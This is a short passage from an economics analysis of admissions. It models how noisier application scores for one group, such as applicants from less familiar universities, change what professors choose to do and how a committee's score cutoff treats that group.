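Abilities are fixed in this model, so it leaves out the effect on investment, but it shows what happens when one group's applications are harder to interpret, perhaps because its members come from less familiar universities. Suppose two groups are equally able, but the error in one group's scores is four times as large. A professor who cares only about ability would set a lower standard for this group and review about three of its applications per student admitted, compared with four for the other group. The students admitted from this group would be worth 1.6 on average, compared with 2.4 for the other. After the cost of reviewing, the professor would gain half as much per student, so would rather search only in the familiar group.

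The committee's cutoff would instead help the unfamiliar group. The cutoff is above the average score, so larger errors push more of a group's members over it, and 36% of the unfamiliar group would qualify, compared with 31% of the familiar one. Letting the committee select would thus give the unfamiliar group places that professors wouldn't offer it. But that group's scores would be no more accurate, so its members' ability would still count for less than it should.
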